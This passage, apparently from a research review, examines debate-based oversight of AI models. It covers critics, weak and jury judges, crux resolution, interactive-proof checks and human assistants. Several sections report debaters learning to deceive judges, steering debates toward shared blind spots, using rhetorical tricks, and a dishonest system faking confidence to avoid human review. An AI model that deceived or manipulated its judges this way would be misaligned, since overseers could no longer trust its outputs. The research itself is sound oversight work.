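An untrained critic would at least not learn to bluff. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by generating many solutions and selecting the ones the judge scored highest. Without a critic, stronger selection on programming problems produced solutions that the judge scored higher but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect even when its objections were not selected, and selecting the most damaging objections made almost no further difference. Kenton and colleagues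 concluded the opposite from preliminary runs, in which a critic that did not learn alongside the generator was no better than none. Gould and colleagues used only 28 questions in their main experiments, and selection can find only tricks that a model already uses occasionally. Real training can develop new ones, which an untrained critic may be less able to handle.

### When a critic helps the judge

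In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked what a critic must be able to do to be useful. They trained no models. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, a second copy of that model said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the solution. They compared this with open consultancy. The judge could see the whole problem in both cases, so the gap between it and the stronger model was one of expertise.

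The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. Accepting wrong answers is the more harmful mistake in training because it rewards the model for errors. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that ability alone did not make it a useful critic. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones in the three pairings where it helped, and about equal to the judge in the other two.

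Judges also differed in how they used the criticism. In an earlier version of a post about the work, Elasky and colleagues describe a problem that asks for a tree, a branching diagram, with *n* points and branches whose sizes add up to a given total *s*. The total must be at least 2*n* − 1, but the proposed program ruled out only totals below *n*. The critic offered the case *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5. The judge worked through this case and correctly rejected a program it had accepted without a critic.

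In another example, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong answer when *n* = 0. The judge made a table that looked like a careful check, but credited the program with a special rule for zero that it did not contain. In that pairing, the judge checked solutions for itself in 82% of the correct verdicts it gave without a critic, but in only 31% of those it gave with one. With a critic, it started to summarise the argument instead.

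The post's June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics and raises the number of pairings in which debate helped to five of eight. A commenter had objected that the original measure might favour debate, because judges who hear only one side tend to agree with that side. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results by averaging the share of right answers the judge accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected. Debate still improved this average by 6 to 14 percentage points in the five pairings.

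In one of the five, the judge did about as well reading only the solution as it did with debate. Debate looked better than a one-sided defence there because the defence had made the judge worse. In the update, judges also did much worse when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often approve whatever the critic says, even when told to check it. Problems that confuse the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would explain some of the drop. But a judge who relies on the critic this much would be easy to mislead once training rewarded the critic for winning.

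### Whether models can stand in for human judges

All the training in these experiments used automatic rewards, and the judge in the debates was always a model. Research without training has used model judges for longer. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used them for nine kinds of task, which took about five million model calls. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped every judge except the weakest when the debaters had information the judge lacked. When the judge could see everything, debate helped a little or not at all, and a judge as capable as the debaters did worse with debate than without it.

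The 2026 training results are more encouraging because they come from mathematics problems with nothing hidden from the judge. Much of the critic's benefit appeared only as training went on and the judge without a critic became less reliable, so an experiment without training would not have shown this.

It is uncertain whether people would respond in the same way. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved the answers of human judges but not those of most models. A person might dismiss a solution written as if it were its own judge, or stop believing a critic who keeps claiming to find catastrophic flaws. A model that stays fixed during training doesn't learn to distrust a trick, even after seeing it thousands of times. But people have other weaknesses, and a debater trained on their verdicts would be rewarded for finding them. It could also learn to steer debates towards questions that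 people get wrong.

Tricks can also carry over from one judge to another. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models that learned to deceive the judge they trained with and then scored well on a popular benchmark that used a different model as judge. Wen and colleagues' programs misled people who had taken no part in training. A debater trained with a model as judge could therefore be good at misleading people, including in ways its developers had not seen.

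No study has yet trained debaters at scale against human judges. Wells and colleagues used 512 debates per training step, so 100 steps would require 51,200 judgements, more than 50 times as many as humans made in Khan and colleagues' main test. At five minutes per debate, that would take about 4,300 hours. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models to train the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results rather than judge individual debates during training.

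Anyone auditing such results has the same difficulty as any other debate judge, but auditing makes a smaller experiment possible. Researchers could save debates from the beginning, middle and end of a training run and show them to people who know less mathematics than the debaters. If those people were less accurate on the later debates while the model judge stayed reliable, the model would be a poor substitute for them.

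## Ways to help a non-expert judge

A debate judge can choose the wrong answer because the honest debater explains badly, because the judge cannot evaluate even a clear explanation, because most people would make the same mistake, or because the argument is too long for anyone to check. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others, and researchers have tried only some remedies on people. The simplest remedies address poor explanation by letting the judge ask questions or by telling the debater what the judge already knows. Remedies for the other problems change the number of judges, the task or the judges themselves.

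### Adding more judges

One way to correct a judge's mistakes is to ask several people and take a majority vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet gave conditions under which this works. There must be two possible answers, every judge must have the same chance of being right, above one half, and the judges' errors must be independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the majority of an odd number of judges then becomes more likely to be right as the number grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

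With seven judges, the majority is right if four, five, six or all seven of them are right. The chance of this is

35*p*⁴(1 − *p*)³ + 21*p*⁵(1 − *p*)² + 7*p*⁶(1 − *p*) + *p*⁷,

where 35 is the number of ways to pick which four judges are right, and 21 and 7 are the numbers of ways to pick five and six. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the terms come to 0.227 + 0.318 + 0.247 + 0.082, so the majority is right 87% of the time. On questions where each judge is right only 30% of the time, the same formula gives 13%. Most people get such a question wrong, so asking more of them makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

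Real judges face both ordinary and misleading questions. Suppose each judge is right on 80% of ordinary questions and 30% of misleading ones, and one question in five is misleading. A single judge is then right 70% of the time overall. A jury of seven, deciding by majority, is right on 97% of the ordinary questions and 13% of the misleading ones. That makes 80% overall, instead of the 87% it would reach if each judge had a 70% chance of being right on every question. A jury of thousands would also score 80%, because it would get every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong.

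A secret ballot does not prevent this, because jurors who cannot influence each other have still seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and perhaps sat in the same noisy room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension that this creates between Condorcet's conditions. Jurors' errors look independent only after we account for everything the jurors have in common, but once we do, there are some questions that each juror will probably get wrong. Larger juries can still be better than smaller ones if jurors are competent more often than they are misled, as in the example, but they will not become infallible.

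Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at AISI, argued in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots, making the misleading questions more common. As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposed debate by jury, in which several people judge each debate. This helps when jurors' errors are fairly independent, but Voudouris warned that voting can amplify a bias that jurors share. In the example, if debaters end 90% of debates on misleading questions, a single judge is right 35% of the time and a jury of seven only 21%.

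Voudouris developed the argument with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. Carro and colleagues report that the paper calls for diverse juries but leaves open how to use jurors' confidence, whether jurors should discuss the case, and whether juries should include both people and AI systems. The paper also argues that a jury must cope with the worst claims debaters could steer it towards. Carro and colleagues could not test this because the debaters in their experiments defended fixed statements.

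Studies suggest that people often make the same errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were correct 75.1% of the time, and the most common rating for each sentence, from an average of 5.5 people, was correct 80.6% of the time. If raters' errors were independent, a majority vote of five equally accurate people would have been correct about 90% of the time. Tied votes may explain some of the shortfall, but some sentences were probably hard for almost everyone. In Carro and colleagues' debates, majorities of three were barely more accurate than individuals who had read a debate.

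Rhetoric is one possible source of shared error. In the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues, one side often used jargon, padding, fallacies or an early framing meant to bias how the judge read what followed. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. If a trick raises every juror's chance of choosing an answer from 50% to 58.6%, it raises the chance that a majority of seven will choose it from 50% to 68%. The average trick may have a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only those that had already swayed at least one of six model judges.

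Juries of AI models have the same weakness. *SLMJury* (2026) took the five small models that were best at judging whether answers were correct and tested all ten possible juries of three. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, and used three times as much computing. The models made mostly the same mistakes, so voting could not correct them.

### Narrowing the dispute to one point

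A judge who cannot evaluate a whole debate might still be able to settle the one point that decides it. Human mediators look for this point, often called the crux, when they help people resolve a disagreement. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach for AI systems in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*.

Two models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, identifies the premise or step behind the disagreement, and decides whether to keep its own answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and chooses an answer. Jiang and colleagues compared this with a version of debate in which the models also started from their own answers but could not change them.

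The test used 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. The two pairs of models were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate defences, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
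| Always taking the first answer of the stronger model in the pair | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution did better than debate in ten of the 12 combinations of questions, models and judge, and the difference was statistically reliable in eight. But a supervisor who knew which model had the better track record and always took its first answer would have done slightly better without any discussion. The results also depended on the pair of models. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, disagreement resolution reached 67.6%, above the stronger model's 64.9%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it reached 56.5%, below both the stronger model and the two separate defences.

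The judge had little effect on these results, because the models reached agreement on about 98% of the questions and GPT-4o-mini, one of the two main judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The experiment therefore barely tested whether a weak judge can settle a crux. Jiang and colleagues call it an "agreement trap" when both models settle on the wrong answer. The models' stated confidence was little help in spotting these cases, since they were usually very confident when they adopted or kept a wrong answer.

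The method addresses poor evaluation mainly by taking the decision away from the judge. It does not address errors that the two models share, because the test left out questions on which they gave the same wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are basically honest, and acknowledge that a dishonest one could undermine their method as easily as debate. Nobody has tested the method with people. A test could stop the models once they have named the crux and ask a person to resolve it.

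### Checks with known error rates

A judge could also ignore how convincing an argument is and count only the checks it passes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) developed this idea in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* for a person reviewing the work of a single model. In an interactive proof, a concept from computer science, a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. The verifier is an algorithm that never makes a mistake, but Zhang and colleagues wanted to allow for human error.

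In their example, a model has written a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that Lee's keynote and panel do not overlap. The organiser then draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. The organiser repeats this process, rejecting the schedule if any check fails and accepting it after enough passes. The organiser may also ask the model for explanations, but never counts them as evidence, however satisfying they are.

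Two error rates determine how many passes are enough. Let *q* be the highest chance that a check will pass a false claim when the person carries it out correctly. Let *c* be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly, so that the rate of human mistakes is at most 1 − *c*. The chance that a false claim passes one check is then at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*),

which assumes the worst, that every botched check lets the false claim through. If the rates stay the same, the chance of passing *m* checks in a row is at most this number to the power *m*. A true claim passes all *m* with a probability of at least *c*ᵐ, provided the model always answers adequately.

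Suppose a check exposes a false claim half the time, as one well-known test of matrix multiplication does, and the person carries out 95% of checks correctly. A false claim then passes each check at most 52.5% of the time and passes five in a row at most 4% of the time. A true claim passes all five at least 77% of the time, with the shortfall due to the person's mistakes. If the person carries out 99% of checks correctly, this rises to at least 95%.

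The schedule is much harder to check this way. If it has 20 requirements and breaks one, a random check has only a one in 20 chance of covering the broken one. A person who is right 95% of the time would need 62 random checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, and would then have only a 4% guaranteed chance of accepting a good one. Checking each requirement once would be better. For an obfuscated argument with one false step in a million, it would take about three million random checks to get below 5%, even if the person never made a mistake.

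Small checks therefore solve the problem of length only when each has a good and known chance of exposing a false claim. For a schedule, random draws from a complete list provide such a chance, but most arguments about whether a computer program or a medical treatment is safe do not come with such a list. The rate of human mistakes is also hard to estimate, because the estimate must allow for fatigue and hold for any answer the model gives, including answers meant to confuse.

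Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with models in place of people. For some pairs of models, but not all, the answers that the checking model accepted without asking for changes were more accurate than the others. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of single steps varied so much that the combined verdicts were unreliable. But in a 2024 study they cite, models trained to convince a weaker model that checked their work also wrote solutions that people with little time found easier to check.

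### Choosing and training judges

Experimenters already select judges, but not always in ways that reduce the errors judges share. Selecting people who agree with one another, as Khan and colleagues did, removes careless judges but can also remove those who notice what the others miss. Testing candidates on questions with known answers avoids this problem if those questions resemble the ones they will judge later. Judges may also need a minimum level of ability to benefit from debate. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only the model judges above a certain level.

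Teaching people to recognise manipulation might also help them judge. In Liu and colleagues' study, only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a rhetorical trick. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, while the other participants chose it 63% of the time. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side manipulative because they had already decided against it. The difference therefore doesn't show that teaching people to notice tricks would improve their verdicts.

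Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist to work through before they decide, including the evidence for each side, the logic of the arguments and the responses to objections. They point out that checklists have made court judges' decisions more consistent. However, more consistent decisions are not necessarily more accurate, and jury members who all follow the same checklist may all overlook whatever it omits.

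Evidence on whether practice and feedback help is mixed. Feedback reduced the curse of knowledge in an experiment on puzzles but not in the earnings study. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study improved with practice. The debate experiments with human judges did not compare judges who had trained with feedback to those who had not, so it is unclear whether such training would help.

### Giving the judge an assistant

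An AI assistant can look for evidence or point out flaws while the person remains responsible for the judgement. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind, described an assistant that searches the web and writes a report for people who check facts. Bridgers said that people can trust it too much, and do worse than they would have alone when it is wrong, or trust it too little, and ignore it when it is right. If the assistant is usually right, an overall improvement can hide the harm from trusting it too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that people might always defer to an assistant that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation, which would remove the benefit of having a person involved.

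Jain and colleagues tested the assistant described in the talk. Working alone, it judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the combined human ratings. They measured its confidence by having it rate each sentence 50 times and taking the share of ratings that agreed. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Using the human ratings for those sentences and the assistant's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

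Jain and colleagues then let people use the assistant on the sentences it was unsure about, and compared ten ways of presenting its work. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only its search results and selected quotations helped them where the assistant was right and did not hurt them where it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, higher than either people or the assistant achieved alone.

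This is the best evidence from human judges that any of these remedies improves judgement. It fits the debates about stories, where judges did better with quotations than with arguments. The assistance addresses poor evaluation. It also partly addresses shared error, because people and the assistant made somewhat different mistakes. But as people improved with practice, quotations and search results stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. An assistant that helps a new judge may therefore need to be changed or removed later.

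The experiment was also easier than a debate. The participants could do their own research online, and the assistant was not trying to mislead them. A dishonest system could express high confidence in a false answer, and the software would then never pass the question to a person. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers online had gained nothing from its suggestions, so help with searching does not always benefit people who lack the background to use what they find.

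### Hiring experts

An expert judge can follow a technical argument and fill in steps that a debater has left out, which addresses both poor evaluation and poor explanation. The main obstacle is the shortage of experts. The 4,300 hours of judging needed for 100 steps of debate training would take one expert roughly two years of full-time work. A jury of seven experts would need 15 years of work between them, and medicine, law and engineering would each need different experts.

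Experts could instead judge only the questions on which an AI rater has low confidence. In Jain and colleagues' study, these were about 15% of the total, which would reduce the judging time from 4,300 hours to about 630. This saving depends on the rater's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. For some questions, there may be very few experts to hire. Liu and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They also note that judging scientific explanations and new hypotheses often takes more than checking a final answer.

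More capable judges also make mistakes of their own. When Elasky and colleagues reviewed their model judges' errors after debates, the stronger judges rarely rejected correct solutions and mostly erred by accepting wrong ones. The weakest judge made both errors about equally often. Human experts may not follow the same pattern, but their habit of automatically filling in missing steps could produce it, because they may not notice that a dishonest debater never justified those steps. Nobody has tested this in a debate.

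Experts in one field have often learned from the same textbooks and teachers, so a jury of them may share the assumptions a debater could best exploit. Adding someone from a neighbouring field, or a careful non-expert who asks about the steps the experts skipped, could make the jury's errors more independent. These jurors would be right less often on ordinary questions, and it is not known how much they would reduce the jury's accuracy.
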